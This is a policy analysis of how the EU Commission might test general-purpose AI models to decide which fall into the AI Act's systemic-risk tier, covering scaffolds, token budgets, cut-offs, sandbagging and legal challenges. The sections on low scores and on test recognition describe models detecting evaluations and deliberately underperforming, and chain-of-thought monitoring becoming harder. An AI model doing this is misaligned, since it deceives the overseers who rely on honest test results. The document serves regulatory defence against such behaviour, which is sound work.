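A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. Giving every model the same fine-tuning halves this to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs, which suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. When models are tested as released, even two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rank more than a fifth of model pairs in opposite orders.

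This result also bears on the case for a single score. After fine-tuning, the first principal component explained 86% of the variance, compared with 69% in the basket proposal's example. A base model's perplexity before fine-tuning predicted its performance afterwards, which gives Pachocki's yardstick some support as a measure of potential. But the 61 models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, and rankings agree more easily over such a wide range than they would among a few leading models.

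*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a way to familiarise models with a task through reinforcement learning, without a separate training set. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA before this step, but the two rankings were much closer afterwards. The rankings on GSM8K and its altered version agreed both before and after. On this evidence, rankings of finished models carry over to new items of a known kind, but not reliably to a different kind of task, even within school mathematics.

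The Commission could test the reference model and the new model on the same unfamiliar tasks, once as released and once after identical practice. This practice could be the light fine-tuning that would be used to measure adaptability under Annex XIII. The Commission should keep both results because they measure different things. If a model outperforms the other only as released, its developer may simply have prepared it better, but users and attackers still benefit from that preparation. If it outperforms the other only after practice, it has potential that others could develop at little expense, especially when anyone can download the model.

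### Predicting success on tasks left out of the test

Another way to check an ability profile is to try to predict results that its makers set aside. Zhou and colleagues did this for 15 models. For each one, they trained a program that estimates how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, based on the question's demands.

The programs were scored by AUROC, the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Suppose a program gives estimates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions the model answered correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs, and the program ranks five of them in the right order, so its AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

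The table compares ADeLe's scales with two other predictors: a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, and a predictor based on the average meaning of the words in them. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the researchers held back | ADeLe's scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
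| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

All three predictors do well on new questions of a familiar kind. On benchmarks outside their training data, the predictor based on word meanings does slightly worse than chance, while ADeLe's keeps most of its accuracy. This is the best evidence for a profile, since a basket score cannot be used to predict which questions a model will get right.

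The predictions lost the most accuracy for OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, whose AUROC fell from 0.85 on individual questions to 0.71 on whole benchmarks. For the older GPT-4o, the drop was only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in their collection of 63 tasks, and expect better coverage to help. On the withheld benchmarks, predicted success rates were more reliable than individual predictions, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model needs a closer look.

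The withheld benchmarks were new to the program that made the predictions, but not necessarily to the models. All 20 were existing benchmarks, and any of the 15 models might have trained on some of them. The experiment therefore shows that a profile can predict results on a withheld benchmark, but not that it would predict how a model behaves in a game without instructions or in a laboratory with unfamiliar equipment. The paper acknowledges that its collection includes few tasks in which a model has to interact with its surroundings.

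### Problems that nobody had solved

Some of the best evidence that models can do more than repeat their training data comes from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since the 1970s. It concerns networks of points connected by lines. If no single line is the only link between two parts of a network, it should always be possible to choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. No earlier proof existed, so the model can't have memorised one.

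An open problem is in some ways the ideal test item, because there is no solution to leak and a proof can be checked. But a regulator can use each problem only once, because the solution becomes training data once published. One success also doesn't establish a success rate, since a model that solved one famous problem after failing at 200 others would get the same publicity as a model that solved the only one it tried. To compare two models, the Commission would have to choose a set of open problems in advance, give both models the same time and computing power, and publish the failures too.

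The proof also shows depth in only one field and leaves open how well the model performs in others. OpenAI was puzzled that the model that had settled the conjecture scored so low on games that untrained people can finish. It attributed the low score to the memory settings, and the higher score with those settings on suggests that it was largely right. Still, nobody could have predicted from the proof that the model would do badly in the games' standard set-up. Mathematics also suits current models unusually well, because it has a huge written record to learn from and a clear way to tell whether an argument works. Planning a biology experiment or persuading a hostile audience offers neither advantage to the same degree.

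A model's depth in one field may still be enough to classify it, but producing a mathematical proof is poor evidence of its skill in the fields where it could do harm.

### Settings that nobody sampled

Testing a random sample of tasks can put an upper bound on how often a model behaves dangerously across the pool the sample came from. If the Commission picks 1,000 unfamiliar tasks at random from a large and varied pool, and the model never does something dangerous, the Commission can be 95% confident that the true rate of such behaviour for that pool is below about 0.3%.

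The same 1,000 results put no limit on the rate of dangerous outcomes in situations outside the pool. If 1% of real use falls outside it, the overall rate could be as high as 1.3%, most of it from situations that were never tested. Running ten times as many tasks could cut the 0.3% from situations inside the pool to 0.03%, but it wouldn't change the other 1%. Reducing that part requires a wider pool, and someone has to think of the situations to add. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, which isn't always true.

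The GPT-5.6 Sol episode shows how easily a tester can leave out something important. The games were original and varied, and the official testers had thought carefully about what makes a task unfamiliar, but they handled the model's memory the same way in every run. Changing two settings tripled the score. If the games had measured a dangerous skill, a regulator relying on the official results would have underestimated it by a factor of three until someone tried the other settings.

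A low score on unfamiliar tasks is a poor reason to close a case permanently. The Commission should record the tools, memory settings and kinds of task behind each decision, and test the model again when a new way of using it becomes common. A high score is safer to act on, because a model that matches the leading models on a new kind of task under fair conditions has that capability, however it might perform in untested settings.

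## Whether a score shows what the model can do

Changing two memory settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on games that come without instructions, without any change to the model. Scores on ordinary benchmarks also depend on the test set-up. A regulator who relies on a low score may clear a model that would have matched the most capable models under better test conditions.

### Small choices that change a score

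The wording of the instructions now matters less than one might expect, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running GPQA-diamond. The programs use differently worded instructions, and their default temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the temperature on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with nothing changed varied about as much.

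The connection to the model can matter more. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting the same open model cut answers short or returned errors. One host never received the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at all three levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service test between its own interface and the standard one. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* explains that memory limits can also affect the result, because a brief spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

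On agent tests, the scaffold (the software around the model) usually affects the score more than anything else the tester controls. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### More tokens and more attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of giving models far more tokens than usual and almost unlimited chances to submit another answer. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same scaffold.

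| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from more tokens (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. The gains from extra tokens also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

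A small gain may just mean that the usual token limit was already generous. Beyond 7.3 million tokens, Terminal-Bench scores hardly rose, but the AI Security Institute reports an improvement of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models may have been close to the highest achievable score. They had solved roughly two thirds of the tasks by their best submission, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, for instance because hidden checks require details that the instructions never mention.

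Resubmitting answers raised scores on every benchmark, partly because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 9 points when the model got no feedback and 25 when it was told whether each answer was correct. Whether a regulator should allow resubmission depends on the harm in question. Someone attacking a computer system often finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so repeated attempts with feedback are realistic, but a patient asking for medical advice can't tell which of five answers is right.

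The newest models gained the most from high token limits. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A low limit therefore reduces scores most for the models that set the standard in Article 3(64). Even a high limit may be too low to show what a model can do. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per task, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

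### The same model in three scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on the same 139 questions in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each question. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, it writes a complete plan before it starts. In the third, it takes turns as a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews the work.

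On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. The results didn't support Starace's prediction, made before the experiment, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, so this dependence may persist as models improve.

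### What a standard protocol has to fix

The two Joint Research Centre proposals would both standardise the test conditions, and they complement each other fairly well.

| Condition | Basket score (Hobbhahn and colleagues) | Ability profile (Burden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written reasoning, no worked examples | One fixed format, plus controlled changes of wording |
| Temperature | 1 | Fixed in advance |
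| Number of runs | One for MMLU-Pro, three for the other question tests | No number given |
| Tools | Command line, Python and a file editor | The same for every model, announced in advance |
| Code | The regulator could supply it | Public scripts, data and code |
| Human help | No rule | None during the test |

At a temperature of 1, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so Hobbhahn and colleagues average several runs. A single run of a small test can be very misleading. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model completed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of the same 15 in an identical rerun.

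The hands-off rule in the ability-profile proposal stops a tester from helping a model that gets stuck. Varying the wording shows whether a score depends on one lucky phrasing. Burden and colleagues ask for public datasets but also for restricted access to test sets, to prevent sandbagging. The Commission could largely meet both demands by publishing the code and a few sample items while keeping the real items secret.

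Neither list of conditions sets a token limit for a whole task or a maximum number of submissions, although these could change some scores by more than 10 points. A protocol should specify both, along with the company that hosts the model, the memory available and what happens when a connection fails.

Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose a model completes 50 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% if refusals count as failures, 62.5% if the tester leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, and points out that this is a choice about which error to prefer. As with hazard tests, the best solution is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Where none exists, the Commission should publish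 the lowest and highest of the three figures.

Without a shared protocol, even one developer's scores are hard to compare over time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic has changed the way it runs SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with a planning tool, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without it. It averaged scores over 5 trials for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Each change may have been sensible, but together they could account for part of any difference between these scores.

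### Identical conditions or the best conditions

Giving every model the same set-up ensures that none has better tools or more time, but a set-up that suits one model can hold another back. Tuning the conditions to each model gets closer to its best performance, though one model may then score higher because its testers worked harder. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what frontier models can do.

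Hobbhahn and colleagues choose identical conditions for all models, which is sound only if a modest set-up lowers every model's score by about the same amount. In Starace's experiment, the loss differed between models. Moving Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from Opus's worst scaffold to its best would raise Opus's score relative to GPT-5.5's by at least 22 points, whether GPT-5.5's score rose or fell.

Other evidence is mixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, and both estimates are very uncertain. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, which found that the models' ranking stayed stable even as their scores changed, perhaps because those models were further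 apart in ability.

Identical conditions are therefore good enough for a first screen, where most models are far from the cut-off. Near the cut-off, the choice of conditions could change the result. Suppose the reference model scores 60% in the common scaffold and 70% in its developer's own, while a new model scores 55% and 72%. The new model trails by 5 points in the common scaffold but leads by 2 when each model uses its developer's own. The second comparison should count for more because users can buy the better set-up, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's memory settings.

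For models near the cut-off, the Commission should run both models in several scaffolds, including the developers' own, with the same token budget, and compare their best results. It should use half of the tasks to choose each model's best scaffold, then score the model with that scaffold on the other half. Otherwise a model tested in more scaffolds would have more chances of a lucky result.

### What the Code of Practice requires

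The EU's most detailed rules on test quality are in the Code of Practice, but they cover only models already in the stricter tier. The final text, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. A provider can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and checks that test data stayed out of training.
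- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Providers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

The code also requires elicitation that is at least state of the art. Testers must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, and must use tools and scaffolds like those the provider expects customers to use. They should have access to the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time for most risks.

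This is much stricter than the basket proposal, which requires only that agent tests be "not terribly underelicited". If the Commission adopted the basket unchanged, a model could stay out of the tier by scoring low on a weaker test than any it would face inside the tier. The Commission doesn't need to apply the full code to every small model, but it should apply it before exempting a model above the compute threshold from the tier because of a low score.

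No official standard yet sets out a procedure for applying these principles. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), Paskov, Berglund and colleagues called for the same three qualities plus portability, meaning that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own machines. They proposed a standing group of independent researchers, perhaps within the Act's scientific panel, to keep the standards current. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) lists good practices for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation.

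The code doesn't mention portability, but shared software already provides some. McFadyen and colleagues used Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing program, as did Starace, and Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest it for the basket. As of late 2026, testers share a vocabulary and some tools, but the code still leaves token budgets, scaffolds and the number of attempts largely to each provider.

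### Developers who want a low score

A developer usually wants its model to look as strong as possible, but a strict legal tier gives it a reason to want a low score on the test that decides which models fall into it. The code creates a similar incentive within the tier, because a model doesn't need independent external evaluation if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on light benchmarks and meets some further conditions.

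Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed ban on training on test items also covers training to lower the score. As a further safeguard against sandbagging, they propose a detailed procedure, which would leave less room for a deliberately weak set-up. If the regulator uses the method the provider claims to have used and gets a substantially better result, the regulator's result would prevail. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers would take a low score as a sign of a poor product.

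Reputation is the weakest of these. A company can publish an excellent score from its own best set-up and give the regulator a mediocre one from the official set-up, and both scores can be accurate. Customers who buy a specialised product may not care about general benchmarks.

The rule about the regulator's result helps when a provider misreports its score, but not when the provider openly uses a weak method, because the regulator will get the same low score by repeating that method. The rule should let the Commission rely on the best result from any reasonable method. That would also cover honest mistakes, such as the failed run that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the basket's table, without requiring anyone to prove intent.

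The basket's three-step screen makes sandbagging more rewarding, because a low score on MMLU-Pro alone ends the testing and a provider would have to hold its model back on only that test. The Commission could reduce this risk by choosing the first test at random from several and by sending some models that score low on it to the later steps anyway.

If a provider has published a model's scores for customers, comparing them with the scores it submits is another easy check. Published scores are fairly reliable on some tests. Epoch AI finds that developers' results on GPQA-diamond match those of independent runs, with some exceptions. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported 65% for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model and Epoch AI measured 55%. If a provider advertises 80% and submits 60%, the Commission should ask for the records behind both scores before it accepts either.

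### Models that recognise a test

A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. The code's definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and it requires providers to use methods that minimise this risk. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the abilities a model would need to escape human control, and the institute tests for it.

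Such tests show what a model can do when an experiment gives it a reason to hold back, but not how often it holds back in an ordinary mathematics or programming test, which is what a regulator needs to know. The Commission therefore has no good basis for correcting scores by a fixed amount.

One possible check is to read the model's written reasoning, which the code mentions as evidence if it is legible and represents what happens inside the model. Those conditions may be getting harder to meet. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway. A tester can also compare results from obvious tests with results from tasks that resemble real work. If the two agree, sandbagging is less likely, but a model might recognise both as tests.

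Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it casts doubt on low scores, especially those of models whose size, training or other results suggested they would do better. If a supervised model solves hard problems that it couldn't have seen before, the result is still evidence of its ability, regardless of what it knew about the test.

### Who should run the test

Providers know their models better than any other party that can run evaluations under the Act, and they have the engineers to fix a broken run quickly. They also have the most to gain from a low score, so a low score from a provider is weak evidence unless somebody else can reproduce it.

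Outside evaluators have less of a stake in the results, but they often have too little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators could use models only as ordinary customers do. Developers usually set the terms in confidential contracts and could influence when and whether results were published. Participation was voluntary, which still causes problems. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the AI Security Institute access, days before the company committed to having outside evaluators work inside it.

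Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. If that is right, no outside evaluator can currently guarantee that a determined developer hasn't sandbagged.

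The paper favours private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with new models. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They acknowledge the danger of this arrangement, citing Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for income.

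A regulator that runs its own tests avoids that conflict and can treat all providers alike, but it needs staff. A pair of testers spending the 20 business days that the code suggests on each model would finish about 11 models in a 220-day working year. Testing the 30 or so models that Epoch AI projects above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 would take three pairs most of a year. A unit that had 36 staff in the summer could provide those six testers, though its staff have other duties.

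The cheapest reliable arrangement is probably to let providers run the first screen with the Commission's code and have the Commission rerun a random sample. If it reran a quarter of all submissions, a provider that submitted four models would have a 68% chance of at least one rerun. The Commission should choose and pay the evaluator when a model is near the cut-off or a provider wants to rebut the compute presumption. The provider would still supply access, the unrestricted version of the model and an engineer to help when something breaks.

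## Setting a cut-off and defending a designation

Even after a carefully run test, the Commission has to decide what score indicates high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the cut-off has to rise as those models improve. A provider can contest the result, and has the most reason to do so if its model scores close to the cut-off.

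### A cut-off that moves

The basket data show how quickly a model can drop out of the tier. With GPT-4o as the reference model, nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities. If the reference model is instead OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only o1-preview and o3-mini have them. The other seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would leave the tier without changing. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this as a normal effect of raising the cut-off.

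A model does not become safer when it leaves the tier. People can still use it to write the same malware, but its provider no longer has to assess its systemic risks, report serious incidents or protect it against theft.

A reasonable argument for removing the designation from older models is that an attacker who can use a much stronger model gains little from a weaker one, and a small regulator should spend its time on the models that add most to the danger. This argument holds only if the stronger models are as easy to misuse. If they have good safeguards and run only on their developers' servers, an older model that anyone can download may be an attacker's best option.

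The Commission could keep such a model in the tier by designating it under Article 51(1)(b), which also covers models with an equivalent "impact". It could also set a fixed cut-off for hazard-specific tests, since a model that gives enough help to make a pathogen remains just as dangerous when other models improve. But a fixed cut-off fits poorly with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to capabilities at the frontier. The Commission would be safer using the cut-off as supporting evidence of a model's impact than as a separate rule.

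The Act doesn't specify the date of the comparison. If a model has to match the best models at the time of its release, it stays in the tier permanently and the tier keeps growing, but if it has to match today's best models, it eventually drops out. The second reading fits better with the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, under which the Commission may reassess whether a designated model "can still be considered" to present systemic risks.

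### Updates every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. The cut-off should fall between the least capable of the most advanced models and the most capable of the rest. This rule is circular, because the regulator must know which models are the most advanced before it can place the cut-off. The rule works best where there is a clear gap in the scores.

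In the basket data, the widest gap among the top ten models is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 1.34. A cut-off of 1.56 would leave a margin of 0.22 on either side, whereas GPT-4o's score is only 0.05 above the next model's. This cut-off would classify six models from four developers, which is close to the number of providers the Code of Practice's drafters expected. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the tier, because the Act's definition concerns the most advanced models.

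The main objection to frequent updates is that they could undermine legal certainty, a principle of EU law under which people must be able to find out in advance what a rule requires of them. A developer plans a large training run months ahead, and the cut-off may change once or twice before the model comes out.

The objection is weaker than it sounds if the cut-off only ever rises, since raising it can remove models from the tier but not add them. It is much stronger when the benchmarks change, because a model that did badly on an old benchmark can do well on a new one. Its provider could then face new duties without having done anything.

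The procedure is also slow. Parliament and Council have three to six months to object to a delegated act, so an update meant to last six months would be three months old at best when it took effect, and at worst already due for replacement. Guidelines are quicker, but they aren't binding, so a provider could dispute the cut-off itself as well as its own score.

A workable compromise would be a delegated act that fixed the method and the dates, with the AI Office publishing the resulting number twice a year. Each model would be subject to the number in force on the day of notification. A court might still object that this left too much discretion to the AI Office, so the method would have to be specific enough for anyone with the same data to calculate the same number.

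### Four correct answers

A small difference in score can decide whether a model falls inside the tier. Mistral Large scored 0.942 in the basket data and missed the cut-off, GPT-4o's score of 0.993, by 0.051. Each effect in the table is the difference between the two models' scores on a benchmark, multiplied by that benchmark's weight.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Effect on GPT-4o's lead |
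|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.5% | 69.7% | +0.099 |
| GPQA-diamond | 43.9% | 41.9% | +0.065 |
| MATH-level-5 | 47.6% | 55.6% | −0.184 |
| HumanEval | 90.2% | 86.6% | +0.071 |
| Total | | | +0.051 |

GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so GPT-4o got 87 right and Mistral Large got 83. At a weight of 3.27, each further correct answer adds 3.27 ÷ 198, or 0.0165, to a model's score. Four more correct answers would have added 0.066 and taken Mistral Large to 1.008, above the cut-off, while three more would have left it just below.

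A difference of four answers could easily be due to chance. The standard error of Mistral Large's score on GPQA-diamond is the square root of 0.419 × 0.581 ÷ 198, or 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying this by the benchmark's weight gives about 0.11 on the combined scale, more than twice the gap of 0.051. GPT-4o's score is just as uncertain, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.16 if their errors are independent. Even if the other three benchmarks had no sampling error, GPQA-diamond would need about 8,000 questions for this gap to reach two standard errors.

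Running the test three times, as the proposal requires, wouldn't solve this. Repeated runs average out the luck in a model's answers to these 198 questions, but not the luck in the benchmark writers' choice of questions. The regulator could make the luck in that choice irrelevant by defining the legal test as a score on exactly these questions. Mistral could then reply that Article 3(64) is about capabilities, and that a gap of four science questions is not a difference in capability.

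Rounding can also change a result. With the published two-decimal weights, GPT-4o would miss the cut-off set by its own score, so an official formula would need weights with more decimal places.

### A grey zone and several reference models

The simplest remedy is an error band around the cut-off. The standard error is 0.16, so a band of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.67 to 1.32. Of the 32 models other than GPT-4o, seven are above the band, 21 are below it, and only Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Amazon's Nova Pro are inside it. The regulator could decide the 28 cases outside the band on the basket score and spend its money on the other four.

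More questions of the same kind would narrow the band, but further tests should mainly cover what the basket leaves out, such as long agent tasks and unfamiliar problems. The regulator should also decide in advance how many rounds of testing there will be, because if it keeps testing until a model passes, some models will pass by luck.

If the result is still unclear after that, the burden of proof should decide the case. The provider has to overcome the presumption if the model is above the compute threshold, so the model stays in the tier. Below the threshold, the Commission has to justify a designation, so the model stays out. Epoch AI puts Mistral Large 2, an earlier version of the tested model, above the threshold. Mistral would therefore have to overcome the presumption, and a score of 0.942 against 0.993 wouldn't be enough.

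The choice of reference model matters far more than sampling error. Mistral Large is 1.85 behind o1-preview, about twelve standard errors, and no reasonable retest would close that gap. A provider with a borderline model would therefore do better to challenge the choice of reference model than the arithmetic.

Using several reference models would make the choice easier to defend, and Article 3(64) refers to "models" in the plural. It would also limit the effect of a faulty test of one reference model, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. But the regulator would have to decide whether a new model must match the best of the group, the average or the weakest. For the top five models in the basket data, the cut-off would be 3.11 for the best (reached by one model), 2.47 for the average (reached by three) or 1.83 for the weakest (reached by all five).

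The weakest member's score is the most defensible cut-off, because either of the other two would exclude models that the regulator had just described as among the most advanced. This choice again makes the cut-off depend on one model's score, so the regulator should test that model with particular care.

### From notification to reassessment

The provider must first notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's summary of Article 52, which isn't binding, applies this duty to models that meet "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". On that reading, a provider must report a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the best models. This gives providers a reason not to test such models, since testing is the only way to find out whether they match.

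The provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, but it must do so with its notification. Notification can come before the final training run begins, when the provider has no test scores and can offer only forecasts. Article 52 doesn't mention further arguments after training or set a deadline for the Commission's answer. The Commission should let providers add test results later, because a rebuttal based on forecasts alone would be almost impossible to check.

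Unless the provider persuades the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, the model stays in the tier. The obvious argument is a low score, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. In principle, the provider could instead concede that its model matches the frontier and argue that some other characteristic makes it harmless.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when it should have, the Commission can designate the model anyway. Article 52(4) allows for designation after an alert from the scientific panel, but mentions only alerts under Article 90(1)(a), which concern a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. It doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, which fall under Article 90(1)(b). This omission makes little practical difference, because the Commission can act on its own initiative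 using the same information.

The Commission could gather its own evidence through an evaluation under Article 92, even though that power isn't meant for classification. A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a frontier model breaks the law, so the Commission could plausibly evaluate a model to find out whether notification was required.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these evaluations that are well suited to the problem of deliberately low scores. The European Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's parameters. It can specify how fast the model must respond, and the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, which makes it harder for the provider to see what the testers are asking.

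The Commission may appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. Automatic exclusion would have ruled out much of the available expertise, because many experienced evaluators work for developers under contract. Providers may object to an expert in writing.

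A designated model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a decision to maintain the designation. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A higher cut-off would probably count as a new reason, so if the cut-off were updated every six months, each designated model could come up for review twice a year. The Commission has to consider the request but doesn't have to reopen the case. Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that entered the tier through notification, however far behind the frontier it falls.

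### What would survive a challenge

A provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul a designation. The EU courts leave the Commission some discretion on technical questions. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice confirmed that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

A test result would be accurate if its records were complete and somebody else could reproduce the score. DeepSeek-R1's entry in the basket data would fail this standard if someone checked the logs. A result would be reliable if the model's lead were larger than the margin of error and held in more than one scaffold. To meet the completeness standard, the Commission would have to discuss every criterion in Annex XIII and disclose the results that favour the provider. If it ran four scaffolds and relied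 on the best one, it would have to explain why that was the right one to use.

The hardest part of defending a designation is linking the evidence to the conclusion. The Commission would have to name the reference models, justify the date of the comparison, and show that it tested all the models under comparable conditions. It would struggle to defend a designation that depended on four answers to GPQA-diamond. It could defend one if a model below the compute threshold beat the weakest reference model by three standard errors in five of six domains, on fresh tasks, and an independent expert got the same result.

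Martino Lena argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and proposes a public taxonomy to reveal the choices behind their safety claims, such as when they stop testing. The Commission makes similar choices when it classifies a model, and its decision would be easier to defend in court if it had published those choices before it knew the scores.

A designation could also fail because of a procedural mistake. When the Commission intends to fine a provider, the implementing regulation gives the provider access to the file and at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. These rules don't cover designations, but Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an authority takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. The Commission should therefore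 follow a similar procedure before it designates a model, and let the provider examine the test records.

### Models that change after the test

Developers often update their models, and other companies modify downloadable ones, so a test result can go out of date within weeks. The Act's test of "substantial modification" for high-risk systems depends partly on a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model has none, so the test doesn't help much in deciding when an altered model counts as a new one. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers and suggest two ways to measure how much a model has changed.

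The direct way is to test both versions and compare their ability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Suppose both versions answer the same 500 questions, and the new one corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes but makes 10 new ones. Its score rises by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3. If it had made 30 new mistakes instead, the score wouldn't have changed, and a regulator would notice the 60 different results only by comparing the answers one by one.

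The easier way is to predict the change from the modification itself, using the training method, the compute or the amount of data. The Commission's guidelines do this by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the Act's threshold for a whole model. Hardly any modification would use that much compute, yet far less training can change a model a great deal, as it did for the small model that improved so much at school mathematics.

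Pacchiardi and colleagues want experiments to check whether such stand-ins predict changes in behaviour. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far fine-tuning can change a model. They also point out that fine-tuning might move a model into the tier by teaching it about biological weapons, or out of the tier by making it forget what it knew, but they don't pursue this possibility.

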